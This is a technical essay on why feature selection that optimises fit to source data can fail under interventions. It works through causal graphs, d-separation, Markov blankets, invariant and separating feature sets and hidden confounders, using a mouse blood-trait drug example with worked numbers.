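# Why feature selection that ignores causal structure can fail when the system is intervened on

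## Prediction, causal graphs and interventions

Feature selection means choosing which measured variables a predictive model will receive as inputs. An analyst or algorithm usually keeps the variables that best predict the outcome in the available data. This makes sense as long as the model is used on the same kind of data, but less sense once someone has intervened on the system, for example by giving a drug, knocking out a gene or changing a policy, because an intervention can change how the variables relate to one another.

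*Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) begins with such a case. A laboratory measures three blood-cell traits in mice, such as the concentrations of red and white cells and the mean volume of a red cell. It has all three values for untreated mice, but only two for mice that received a drug, and the third must be predicted. The missing trait is the outcome, Y, and the other two are X1 and X3 (Y is X2 in the paper). The analyst can learn from the untreated mice how Y relates to the other traits, and must choose whether to use X1, X3 or both as features. The features that best predict Y in the untreated mice fail to predict it well in the treated mice.

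Machine learning researchers treat this problem as domain adaptation. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, define a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and outcome. The source domain supplies labelled data, meaning cases with a known outcome, and the target domain is where the predictions have to work. In their example, a classifier predicts heart disease from age and cholesterol, with patients in Budapest as the source and patients in Long Beach, California, as the target. The Budapest patients are younger on average, and a classifier trained on them predicts poorly in Long Beach. No intervention caused that age difference, whereas a known physical intervention separates the treated mice from the untreated ones. In the mouse experiment, the target domain is therefore also an interventional domain, and the analyst can use knowledge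 of the intervention.

### Structural equations and causal graphs

Even a strong correlation between two variables doesn't establish what would happen to one if somebody changed the other. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) use the old example of storks, whose frequency correlates with the human birth rate. A model could predict births from the number of storks, but a politician who wants to know whether more storks would mean more babies is asking about an intervention. Statistical learning normally assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution, and this assumption does not cover interventions.

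A structural causal model adds the missing information with one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term for unmeasured influences. *Causal Structure Learning* (Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen, 2017) uses an arrow in place of the equals sign because each equation describes how a value is produced. For example, "Y = X1 + noise" means that X1 and noise together produce Y. Solving for X1 is correct algebra, but the resulting equation doesn't describe how X1 is produced.

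The equations get their causal content from an assumption called autonomy, which means that each equation stays the same when another is changed. Heinze-Deml and colleagues model a gene knockout by replacing that gene's equation and keeping the rest. They note that this does not work for a knockout with significant off-target effects, because it changes other equations too. They suggest treating such an experiment as a simultaneous intervention on every gene it directly affects.

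The causal graph shows which variables depend directly on which others. Each variable is a node, with an arrow pointing to it from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation. Those variables are its parents, and it is their child. Its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards. In the mouse example, the graph of the three traits is X1 → Y → X3, so X1 is a parent of Y, X3 is a child of Y, and both Y and X3 are descendants of X1. The graph does not show the strength or shape of each dependence. It also depends on which variables the laboratory measured, so the arrow from X1 to Y may stand for a long biochemical sequence, none of whose steps appear in the data.

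### Surgical and soft interventions

In this framework, an intervention changes some of the structural equations. The cleanest kind, a surgical intervention, replaces a variable's equation with a value, so the variable no longer responds to its parents. A soft intervention keeps the dependence on the parents but alters the mechanism or the noise. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give the example of an inhibitor or enhancer that lowers or raises the amount of a messenger RNA in a cell. If it multiplies the concentration by a fixed factor, it adds a constant to the log concentration and so shifts its mean. *SCOUT* (2026), a recent method for learning causal graphs that may contain feedback loops, covers three types of soft intervention: a shift in the mean of the noise, a change in its variance, and new parameters in the function itself.

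Magliacane's 2022 lecture slides, *Causality-inspired ML*, compare two kinds of intervention on a variable that initially equals −2Y plus noise. A surgical intervention sets the variable to 1, so it no longer carries any information about Y. A change of mechanism makes it 10Y plus noise, so it rises with Y instead of falling. Neither intervention changes the equation for Y.

A drug given to a mouse is usually closer to a soft intervention. The animal still makes blood cells through much the same physiology, but the drug raises or lowers some of the levels.

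### One graph for both domains

We have so far used separate models for untreated and treated mice, but they share most of their equations, and a single model is easier to reason with. Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, combine such models by adding variables that describe the circumstances of each measurement. They illustrate this with a drug trial in which some patients get aspirin and others a placebo, and researchers record how bad each headache is two hours later. The researchers can keep one table per group, or a single table with an extra column for the treatment. With the single table, asking whether the groups differ means asking whether the treatment column and headache severity are statistically dependent.

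For the mice, the extra column is the domain indicator C1, which is 0 for an untreated mouse and 1 for a treated one. C1 enters the structural equations like any other variable, so that the old equation applies when C1 is 0 and the new one applies when it is 1. In the graph, an arrow runs from C1 to each variable whose equation the intervention changes. The construction covers both surgical and soft interventions. The idea is older than the paper, and Mooij and colleagues trace it through the literature under names such as "force variables", "regime indicators" and "selection variables".

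An analyst can use a causal graph without knowing all of its arrows. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) draw a graph for predicting skin cancer from its causes and symptoms in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom gets an arrow from the indicator, and another gets a dashed arrow because it may or may not shift.

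Two restrictions matter for the mice. The first is that no arrow may run from the measured traits into C1. This holds if the experimenters choose which mice to treat without looking at their blood. Mooij and colleagues note that it fails in the clinic when a doctor examines a patient first and chooses the treatment based on the results.

The second restriction is that no arrow may run from C1 to Y. The drug may change Y through X1, but it may not change the equation for Y. Magliacane and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption but argue that the task seems to need something like it. If the drug could change that equation in an unknown way, data with no Y values from treated mice would not constrain Y in those mice. Their defence is strongest for gene knockouts, where present biology makes it reasonable to suppose that removing one gene directly affects only that gene's expression.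 The case is weaker for a drug, which may act on many things at once. The laboratory also cannot test the assumption by comparing Y in treated and untreated mice with equal X1, because it has no Y values from treated mice.

### d-separation

With C1 in the graph, whether a relation carries over from one domain to the other becomes a question about independence. The distribution of Y given a feature set A is the same in both domains exactly when Y is independent of C1 given A. A graphical rule called d-separation identifies such independences from the arrows.

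The rule applies to paths, which DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears* defines as unbroken sequences of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It depends on how the arrows meet at each variable in between, and they can meet in only three ways.

*Computational Intelligence Chapter 10, Lecture 4* (Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, 1998) gives an example of a **chain** in which a fire alarm makes people leave a building, and their leaving leads to a report. The alarm and the report are dependent, but the alarm affects the report only through people leaving. If we already know whether people left, learning whether the alarm went off tells us nothing more about the report.

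In a **fork**, two variables have a common cause. For example, a fire sets off an alarm and produces smoke. The alarm and smoke are correlated because the fire causes both, but they become independent once we know whether there is a fire.

In a **collider**, two arrows point into the same variable. Conditioning on that variable can make its independent causes dependent, whereas conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the dependence between the outer two. In an example from University of Washington lecture slides, a car's battery powers the radio and the ignition, and the car starts only if the ignition works and there is fuel in the tank. Normally, a driver can't learn anything about the fuel from whether the radio plays. But if the car won't start and the radio plays, the battery is probably fine, so an empty tank becomes a more likely explanation. According to RPAI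 Lab's *Preliminaries d SEPARATION*, this happens because confirming one cause "explains away" the other. Statisticians call the pattern Berkson's paradox.

In general, a set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants. A set that blocks every path between two variables d-separates them, so they are independent given the set. A feature set that d-separates C1 from Y is called a separating set.

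Inferring independences in the data from the graph requires only the structural model, without feedback loops. Inferring the graph from the data also requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Two causal routes of equal strength and opposite sign between the same two variables would violate this assumption, because their effects would cancel and the variables would appear independent.

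### The mouse example in numbers

Magliacane and colleagues describe the link between X1 and Y as about as strong as the link between Y and X3 but much noisier. The drug acts on X1 and X3. The following equations fit that description.

| Variable | Source domain (C1 = 0) | Target domain (C1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | X1 = N_1 | X1 = a + N_1 |
| Y | Y = X1 + N_Y | Y = X1 + N_Y |
| X3 | X3 = Y + N_3 | X3 = Y + t + N_3 |

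The noise terms N_1, N_Y and N_3 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances 1, 1 and 0.25, respectively. X1 therefore has mean 0 and variance 1 in the source domain. Both links have a coefficient of 1, and the difference in noise makes X3 typically closer to Y than X1 is. The sizes of the two shifts, a and t, are fixed, and either may be zero or negative.

The indicator C1 combines the two columns into one model: X1 = a·C1 + N_1, Y = X1 + N_Y and X3 = Y + t·C1 + N_3. The intervention is soft because X3 still depends on Y. It leaves the equation for Y unchanged but affects Y through X1. The means of X1 and Y both rise by a, and the mean of X3 rises by a + t. The graph has two paths between C1 and Y, the chain C1 → X1 → Y and the path C1 → X3 ← Y, which has a collider at X3.

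### Why this is not covariate shift

Much work on domain adaptation assumes a milder kind of change, called covariate shift. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the distribution of the inputs, P(X), differs between domains but the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X), does not. Schölkopf and colleagues connect this with predicting an effect from its cause. Their example is predicting splicing, a step in the processing of genetic messages, from genomic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but the basic mechanism may well have stayed the same through evolution, in which case a model of it should carry over from one species to another.

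Under covariate shift, a simple rule fitted to limited data may still predict poorly in the target domain. It will be most accurate where the source domain has many cases, and the target domain may have most of its cases elsewhere. The standard remedy is importance weighting, which weights each source case in proportion to how much more common its inputs are in the target domain than in the source. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the weights, because P(Y | X) is the same in both domains and cancels out.

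Whether a problem is one of covariate shift depends on which variables the domain indicator has arrows to. In *Semi-Generative Modelling*, von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2018) state the covariate shift assumption as Y being independent of the domain given all the inputs. Their example is predicting a disease from risk factors and symptoms. If two regions differ in how many people smoke but the disease behaves the same way in both, the assumption holds, even with symptoms among the inputs. It fails if the domain has an arrow to a symptom, because the symptom is then a collider between the domain and the disease, and using it as an input opens the path between them.

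The mice are in that second situation. If t were zero, the drug would act only on X1, and the problem would be covariate shift, however large a was. When t is not zero, the average difference between X3 and Y is t in treated mice and zero in untreated mice, so the same readings of X1 and X3 predict different values of Y in the two domains. Importance weighting does not help, because it changes how much each combination of readings counts in training but not the value of Y that the model learns to associate with it. Kouw and Loog call this kind of change concept shift and exclude it from their review because dealing with it requires labelled data from both domains. The laboratory has no labels for its treated mice, but it may know the causal graph.

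## How fit to the source data ranks predictors

Standard feature selection methods use only the labelled source data, here from the untreated mice, and no causal graph. A model with fewer variables takes less work to use and can make better predictions. In genomics, leaving variables out is nearly unavoidable because a single dataset can contain tens of thousands of them, as Yu, Liu and Li point out in *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018).

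### What the methods optimize

*Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection* (Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues, 2010) divides feature selection methods into filters, wrappers and embedded methods.

A filter scores variables with a statistic before anyone fits the predictive model. The most common filters measure how strongly each variable is associated with the outcome and keep the top few. For an outcome with two classes, *Feature Ranking Using Linear SVM* (Chang and Lin, 2008) uses the F-score, which compares the distance between the class averages with the spread inside each class. The F-score considers one variable at a time, so it can pick two near-copies of the same measurement. Other filters use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and subtract a penalty for overlap with variables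 already selected.

A wrapper fits the predictive model on many subsets of the variables and compares the errors. With m variables there are 2^m subsets, which is 4 for the two candidate features in the mouse example and over a billion for 30. Exhaustive search is therefore rare, and stepwise methods add or remove one variable at a time. Training error is not useful for comparing subsets, because in least squares it never rises when the model gets another variable. Wrappers usually rely on cross-validation instead. The analyst splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model on nine, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats until each part has served once as the test.

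Embedded methods select variables while fitting the model. The best known is the lasso, which minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty makes some coefficients exactly zero, which removes those variables from the model. Analysts usually set the penalty's strength by cross-validation.

Random forests have a similar built-in check, the out-of-bag error. A forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data, so about a third of the trees are grown without a given case. The out-of-bag error is the error of those trees on that case, averaged over all cases. Magliacane and colleagues' baseline scores every subset of features by this error and keeps the one with the lowest error.

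Cross-validation and the out-of-bag error both estimate source risk, the expected error on new cases from the source domain. The lasso minimizes a penalized version of the error on the source data, and filters use association with the outcome as a substitute that is faster to compute. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, object that all of these methods optimize performance under a single training distribution and so guarantee nothing under another. In their example of a credit model, home ownership may correlate with default because of economic conditions in one region. A standard method will select home ownership because of that correlation, and the model will fail in a market where the correlation is absent.

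### The Markov blanket

With unlimited data, every model can find its best coefficients. Using all the variables then gives the lowest possible source risk, because a model can ignore any variable that doesn't help. A smaller set may do just as well. The Markov blanket of Y is the smallest set of variables that makes all the others useless for predicting Y. The survey *Causality-based Feature Selection* (2019) calls this smallest set the Markov boundary and uses "blanket" for any sufficient set, even the set of all variables.

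If the data are faithful to the graph and there are no hidden confounders (unmeasured common causes), the blanket consists of Y's parents, its children and the other parents of those children. Yu and colleagues give the example of lung cancer, whose parents in their graph are smoking and genetics and whose children are coughing and fatigue. Allergy also belongs to the blanket because it is another cause of coughing. By d-separation, conditioning on the parents blocks the paths that enter Y from its causes, and conditioning on the children blocks the chains that run through them to later effects. But coughing is a collider between cancer and allergy, so conditioning on it makes allergy informative about cancer, because a cough is weaker evidence of cancer in a patient with an allergy.

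The blanket, M, is the best set of predictors in the source domain. Under squared error, the best prediction from M and the remaining variables, W, is the conditional mean E(Y | M, W), and no predictor that uses only some of the variables can have a lower risk. Y is independent of W given M by the definition of the blanket, so E(Y | M, W) = E(Y | M), and the blanket alone reaches the minimum risk. Yu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for mutual information, which the blanket maximizes.

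For this result, Aliferis and colleagues require a learner that can represent the distribution of Y given the blanket, and a loss function that rewards estimating this whole distribution accurately with as few variables as possible. Squared error only rewards estimating the mean accurately. If a variable affects the spread of Y but not its mean, it belongs to the blanket, but leaving it out does not increase squared error.

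Some researchers call a search for the blanket "causal feature selection", a name that can mislead because the blanket contains effects as well as causes. Yu and colleagues show that ordinary filters are cruder ways of finding the same set. *Causality and Robust Optimization* (2020) likewise treats sparse regression and selection by mutual information as approximate ways of finding it. According to Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection*, finding the blanket amounts to finding causes only where the outcome cannot cause any of the features, as when they predict whether a hard disk will fail from readings taken earlier. The mouse example does not meet this condition, because X3 is an effect of Y. In the source domain the blanket of Y is {X1, X3}, which is everything the laboratory measured.

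In *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (2020), Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues tested the Markov blanket in simulations. They generated 100,000 datasets from random causal graphs, each with 10,000 cases and 25 variables, and compared eight ways of predicting a binary outcome. They measured calibration error, the gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In the 62,159 datasets where they could score all eight methods, the average error of logistic regression was 0.0196 using the blanket, 0.0198 using all 24 other variables and 0.0221 using only the outcome's parents.

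The blanket's lead over the full set is tiny, and the full set did better in 43% of those datasets. Calibration is also a weak test of accuracy, since a model that gives every patient the average risk is well calibrated. But the result for the parents fits the theory that keeping only the causes has no advantage within a single distribution. The usual approximations can also be rough. In the simulations, the lasso picked exactly the blanket in at least one of its ten cross-validation rounds in only 15% of the datasets, and in most of those the blanket was empty or had a single member.

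### What another variable costs

With limited data, even the Markov blanket may not be the best set of predictors, because we have to estimate a coefficient for every variable in it. For least squares, we can calculate exactly how much error this adds.

If the k features in a set A are jointly normal with Y and all the means are known to be zero, then Y = β·A + R, where β holds the best coefficients and R is the part of Y that the features cannot predict. R is independent of the features, and its variance, σ², is the approximation error, the risk that would remain with unlimited data. Adding a variable to A lowers σ² or leaves it unchanged.

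The analyst estimates β from n cases and gets b. For a new case, the prediction error is R − (b − β)·A. The new case's R has nothing to do with the training data or with the new features, so the two parts contribute separately to the expected square:

expected risk = σ² + E[((b − β)·A)²]

The second term is the estimation error. With a single feature X, least squares misses β by ΣXᵢRᵢ / ΣXᵢ². For given feature values, this miss has mean zero and variance σ² / ΣXᵢ². Its average effect on a new prediction is that variance times the variance of X. Now ΣXᵢ² divided by the variance of X follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, and the reciprocal of such a variable averages 1/(n − 2). So the estimation error is σ²/(n − 2). With k features a matrix takes the place of the sum, and the estimation error becomes σ² × k/(n − k − 1). Adding the two parts gives

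expected risk = σ² × (n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) prove this formula for independent features in *Two models of double descent for weak features* and credit it to Breiman and Freedman (1983). The formula also holds for correlated features such as X1 and X3, because a linear change of variables makes them independent without changing the least-squares predictions.

Adding a variable lowers the first factor and raises the second, which is the bias-variance trade-off. The variable lowers the risk if it removes more than a fraction 1/(n − k − 1) of the residual variance, where k is the number of features already in the model. With one feature and 10 cases, the new variable has to remove more than an eighth. With 1,000 cases, about a thousandth is enough.

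The formula applies only when n is at least k + 2. The expected risk becomes infinite as k approaches n, but Belkin and colleagues show that it can fall again when there are many more features than cases, if the model uses the smallest coefficients that fit the data. In one of their settings, with 40 cases and 100 features, the analyst does not know which features matter. Using all 100 gives an expected risk of about 0.67, compared with 1.04 for using none. Using fewer variables is therefore not always better, even when nothing shifts. An analyst who knew in advance which features were most useful would still do best with no more features than cases.

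### The choice for the mice

In the source domain, the equations for the mice were Y = X1 + N_Y and X3 = Y + N_3. The variances were 1 for X1, 1 for N_Y and 0.25 for N_3, so Y had variance 2.

Predicting Y from X1 alone leaves N_Y unexplained, so the residual variance is 1. X3 has variance 2.25 and covariance 2 with Y, so its best coefficient is 2/2.25, or 0.889, and the residual variance is 2 − 2²/2.25 = 0.222. With both features, the analyst has two estimates of Y with independent errors, X1 with error variance 1 and X3 with error variance 0.25. The reciprocals of these variances sum to 1 + 4 = 5, so the residual variance is 1/5, or 0.2. The best prediction is 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X3.

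The formula then gives the expected source risk for a laboratory with n untreated mice:

| Feature set | Residual variance | n = 10 | n = 12 | n = 20 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {X1} | 1 | 1.125 | 1.100 | 1.056 | 1.010 |
| {X3} | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.224 |
| {X1, X3} | 0.200 | 0.257 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.204 |

With 10 mice, X3 alone is the best choice, because adding X1 would remove only a tenth of the residual variance and the threshold at that sample size is an eighth. The two sets tie at 12 mice, and the blanket is better from 13 onwards. (If the laboratory also had to estimate the means, the tie would come at 13.) These are averages over many possible samples, so cross-validation with about a dozen mice could easily select either set.

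X1 alone never ranks first. It needs as many coefficients as X3 and leaves 4.5 times the residual variance, so its expected risk is 4.5 times that of X3 at every sample size. Yet X1 is the only cause of Y that the laboratory measured, and the drug doesn't change the equation that links X1 to Y.

### Why effects get in

X3 has an advantage because it is a noisy copy of Y, including N_Y, the part of Y that arises independently of X1. X1 contains no information about N_Y, and neither does any cause of Y that acts through X1, so predictions from these causes can never get below a risk of 1.

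X3's advantage over X1 shrinks as X3 becomes a noisier copy of Y. If N_3 has variance v, predicting Y from X3 alone leaves a residual variance of 2v/(2 + v), which stays below the 1 left by X1 until v reaches 2. At that point, X3 has twice the noise variance of the link from X1 to Y, yet predicts Y as well as X1 does. Even when v is above 2, adding X3 to X1 removes a fraction 1/(1 + v) of the residual variance, which is enough to justify including X3 once n exceeds v + 3. With v = 10, X3 would be a very poor measurement of Y, but 14 mice would be enough to justify including it.

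Effects aren't always better predictors than causes, since an effect can add little when the measured causes nearly determine Y. But an effect that carries any extra information about Y will be selected once the sample is large enough, and the trade-off doesn't penalize it for being an effect.

Chang and Lin ranked features for the 2008 Causality Challenge, in which some test sets came from systems that the organisers had manipulated. They used the feature weights in a linear support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. Direct causes and direct effects both ranked near the top, which Chang and Lin considered reasonable for a method that ignores causal relations.

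### What cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation may not expose an unsuitable feature, because the cases it holds out to test each model also come from the source domain. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) define prediction error for a future case drawn from the same distribution as the training data. For least squares in a linear model, they prove that cross-validation is better understood as an estimate of the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population than of the error of the model at hand. The same holds for a single split into training and test data, for the bootstrap and for Mallows' Cp, a formula that corrects the training error for the number of variables.

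The average they describe is the quantity in the mouse table. Cross-validation estimates that average with some noise, and the usual confidence intervals understate the noise. In one of their simulations, with 90 cases and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

Using more untreated mice makes the cross-validated risk a more precise estimate of the risk in untreated mice, which is 0.2 for the blanket. Ignoring the dependence between the parts of the split, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.2 × √(2/n), or 0.02 with 200 mice and 0.002 with 20,000.

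These calculations do not include a and t, the drug's effects on X1 and X3. Kostin and colleagues write every risk with a subscript for its distribution, and each entry in the table would have the subscript of the source domain. The trade-off is between approximation error and estimation error within that distribution, with no term for a change to another distribution. The error for treated mice also depends on t, and untreated mice provide no information about t, however many there are.

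One task in the Causality Challenge had 999 features, 500 training cases and three test sets, two of them manipulated. Chang and Lin measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In cross-validation, the best AUC for their feature ranking was 1.0000. It scored 0.9998 on the unmanipulated test set but 0.9556 and 0.8392 on the manipulated ones, even though the organisers used whichever number of top-ranked features did best on each test set. The organisers estimated that causal knowledge would have allowed 0.9980 and 0.9543 on the manipulated sets. Chang and Lin's entry still came first on that task, so the other entrants had not solved the problem either. Because all three test sets shared one training set, cross-validation could give only one score for all of them.

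## Which relations to the outcome an intervention changes

Cross-validation on untreated mice gives X3 the same score whatever the drug does. To tell whether X3 will still predict Y in treated mice, the laboratory needs the causal graph, including the arrows from C1 that show where the drug acts.

### Invariant and separating sets

A feature set A is invariant if the distribution of Y given A is the same in both domains:

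P(Y | A, C1 = 0) = P(Y | A, C1 = 1)

The laboratory can't check this directly without Y values from treated mice. But anyone who knows the causal graph can check from the graph alone whether A is a separating set, meaning a set that blocks every path between C1 and Y.

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2018) describes invariance as covariate shift that holds for a subset of the features. Ordinary covariate shift is the special case in which that subset includes every feature.

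Every separating set A is invariant, because d-separation makes Y independent of C1 given A, so the probabilities of Y given A are the same for C1 = 0 and C1 = 1.

The algebra is short for the mice. Their joint distribution has one factor per structural equation:

P(X1, Y, X3 | C1) = P(X1 | C1) × P(Y | X1) × P(X3 | Y, C1)

To predict Y from X1 alone, we integrate over X3, and the last factor integrates to 1. Dividing by P(X1 | C1) then leaves P(Y | X1), which does not contain C1. To predict Y from both features, we have to keep the last factor:

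P(Y | X1, X3, C1) ∝ P(Y | X1) × P(X3 | Y, C1)

C1 does not drop out this time, so {X1, X3} need not be invariant.

Invariance is less useful when the domains barely overlap. Patel (2026) points out in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that invariance is only meaningful for feature values that occur in both domains. If the drug raised X1 by 10, hardly any untreated mouse would have the X1 of a treated one, so the laboratory would have to extrapolate. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the relation is linear.

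For squared error, a weaker condition than invariance is enough. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, only require the mean of Y given A to be the same in every domain. If the drug made N_Y more variable without changing its average, the distribution of Y given X1 would change, but the best prediction from X1 would still be X1 itself.

### Why the converse needs faithfulness

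A set that leaves a path open is usually not invariant, but it can be. Magliacane and colleagues write that the distribution of Y given X3 changes in the treated mice, but correct this to "may differ" in a footnote.

The numbers from the mouse example show how it could stay the same. If X3 is the only feature, both paths between C1 and Y are open. In untreated mice the best prediction is (8/9)·X3. In treated mice Y has mean a and X3 has mean a + t, while the variances are unchanged, so the best prediction is

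a + (8/9)·(X3 − a − t) = (8/9)·X3 + (a − 8t)/9

If a happens to equal 8t, the drug's effects along the two paths cancel and the last term is zero. The spread of Y around the prediction is also the same in both domains, so {X3} is invariant even though it is not a separating set.

Faithfulness rules out such coincidences. They are rare in the sense that a drug with randomly drawn effects would have zero probability of satisfying a = 8t exactly, because the pairs (a, t) that do so form a line in a plane. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a linear Gaussian model with two variables and notes that it is well known for linear Gaussian models in general.

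Near-coincidences are more worrying. With a = 7.9t, a modest sample would not reveal that {X3} fails to be invariant. *Causal Inference* (2025) describes a stricter assumption, strong faithfulness, which requires every dependence the graph allows to exceed some threshold. Cancellation can also occur without finely tuned coefficients. Patel gives the example of an outcome whose response to its causes levels off. A shift in one cause can push the outcome onto the flat part of the curve, where shifts in the other causes no longer affect it.

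The graph can therefore be used to prove that a set of features is safe, but an open path shows only that the set may be unsafe. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) uses d-separation in the same way, concluding from an open path only that there may be a dependence.

### Interventions on a cause, an effect or both

Which sets are separating depends on where the arrows from C1 go. For the graph X1 → Y → X3, the answers are:

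| The intervention acts on | {} | {X1} | {X3} | {X1, X3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| X3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| X1 and X3 | no | yes | no | no |
| X1, which shares a hidden confounder with Y | no | no | no | no |
| Y | no | no | no | no |

The empty set {} stands for using no features and predicting the average Y of the untreated mice for every treated mouse.

If the drug acts only on X1, the only path from C1 to Y is C1 → X1 → Y, and including X1 as a predictor blocks it. Adding X3 alongside X1 is also safe because, although X3 is an effect of Y, the drug does not change how Y produces it.

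X3 is still not safe by itself, even though the drug does not act on it. Inferring a cause from its effect also depends on how common each value of the cause is, just as a positive medical test is more likely to be right where the disease is common. If treated mice tend to have a higher Y, a given reading of X3 goes with a somewhat higher Y than it did before. Including X1 accounts for that difference.

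If the drug acts only on X3, the path is C1 → X3 ← Y. X3 is a collider, so the path is blocked unless X3 is among the features. Y has the same distribution in treated and untreated mice, so even the empty set of features is safe.

The drug in the running example acts on both X1 and X3. The feature set must include X1 to block the chain and exclude X3 to keep the collider closed. Only {X1} meets both conditions, but it did not rank first on the source data at any sample size.

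### Interventions on another cause of an effect

Leaving a variable out can also break invariance. In the earlier graph, lung cancer and allergy both cause coughing. Suppose a model trained at one clinic has to predict cancer at a second clinic where more patients have allergies. The path from C1 to cancer is C1 → allergy → cough ← cancer.

Suppose that 10% of patients at each clinic have cancer, that allergy is independent of cancer, and that patients cough exactly when they have at least one of the two. Allergy affects 20% of patients at the first clinic and 60% at the second. At the first clinic 28% of patients cough, so a coughing patient has cancer with probability 0.10/0.28, or 36%. At the second clinic 64% cough, and the probability is 16%. A model trained at the first clinic that uses coughing alone will therefore overestimate the risk for coughing patients at the second.

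A model that also includes allergy avoids this problem. At either clinic, a patient who coughs without an allergy certainly has cancer. If the patient has an allergy, the cough gives no information about cancer, and the probability of cancer is 10% at both clinics. In the graph, including cough opens the path through the collider, but including allergy blocks it again. The safe feature sets are therefore {}, {allergy} and {cough, allergy}, while {cough} fails.

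A filter that scores one variable at a time would wrongly keep coughing but drop allergy, because allergy by itself is unrelated to cancer. Patel therefore treats invariance as a property of a set of features, since whether coughing is invariant depends on what else is in the model.

Including allergy helps only because the difference between the clinics acts through it. If the second clinic handed out cough medicine, C1 would have a direct arrow to coughing, and no set that includes coughing would be separating.

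### Hidden confounders

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) describes a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease. The records don't include smoking. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it, and these effects are the same everywhere, but hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers.

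In this graph, aspirin predicts cancer because smoking affects both, not because aspirin affects cancer. How well it predicts cancer depends on the hospital's prescribing policy. Including aspirin opens the path C1 → aspirin ← smoking → cancer. Including chest pain also opens it, because chest pain is a descendant of aspirin. The only separating set is the empty set, so the model could only give every patient the average risk. If the records included smoking, all three features together would be a separating set.

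Hidden confounders can even make a direct cause unsafe. Suppose an unmeasured trait H affects both X1 and Y in the mice:

X1 = a·C1 + H + N_1
Y = X1 + H + N_Y

H and N_1 are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. In untreated mice, H accounts for half the variance of X1, so the best guess of H is X1/2 and the best prediction of Y is 1.5·X1. In treated mice, the drug contributes an amount a to X1, and only the remainder, X1 − a, carries information about H. The best guess of H is then (X1 − a)/2, and the best prediction of Y is 1.5·X1 − a/2.

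The drug has changed how X1 relates to the unmeasured part of Y, although the equation for Y is the same and X1 is still a cause of Y. On the graph, X1 is the middle of the chain C1 → X1 → Y and a collider on C1 → X1 ← H → Y. Including X1 blocks the chain but opens the other path, and leaving it out does the reverse. Adding X3 blocks neither path, so no set of measured features separates C1 from Y. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' guarantee that the causes of Y form an invariant set does not apply here, because it requires independent noise terms, which rules out hidden confounders such as H.

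A hidden confounder of a feature and Y does not harm prediction if the intervention does not affect that feature. If the drug acted only on X3, a model that predicts Y as 1.5·X1 would be right in both domains. Its coefficient would still overstate the causal effect of X1, since raising X1 by 1 raises Y by only 1.

### Interventions on the outcome itself

If C1 has an arrow to Y, no variable lies between them on that path, so no feature set can block it. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that no stable feature set exists in this case, and Magliacane and colleagues assume the case does not arise.

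The way a variable responds to the outcome may still be the same in both domains. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, show how to use this when the outcome is a class, such as ill or healthy. Suppose an illness has become more common for unknown reasons, but a blood test responds to it as before. In the source domain, 60-year-olds average 10 on the test if they are ill and 4 if they are healthy. If 60-year-olds in the target domain average 7, half must be ill.

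In general, if the two averages at age x are g₁(x) and g₂(x), and the average in the target domain is m(x), the proportion who are ill is

(m(x) − g₂(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₂(x))

The analyst learns g₁ and g₂ from labelled source data and m from unlabelled target data. The probability of illness at a given age changes between domains, but the formula that turns m(x) into that probability does not. Goddard and Xiang call this environment-label separation. It requires an effect of the outcome that the intervention does not act on, and g₁ and g₂ must differ. The test is useful here because the link from illness to test result is stable, whereas an ordinary invariant set needs a stable prediction from test result to illness.

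### The stable blanket

If there are no hidden confounders and the intervention does not act on Y directly, the largest separating set contains every measured variable except the children of Y that the intervention acts on and the descendants of those children. This set is the stable blanket.

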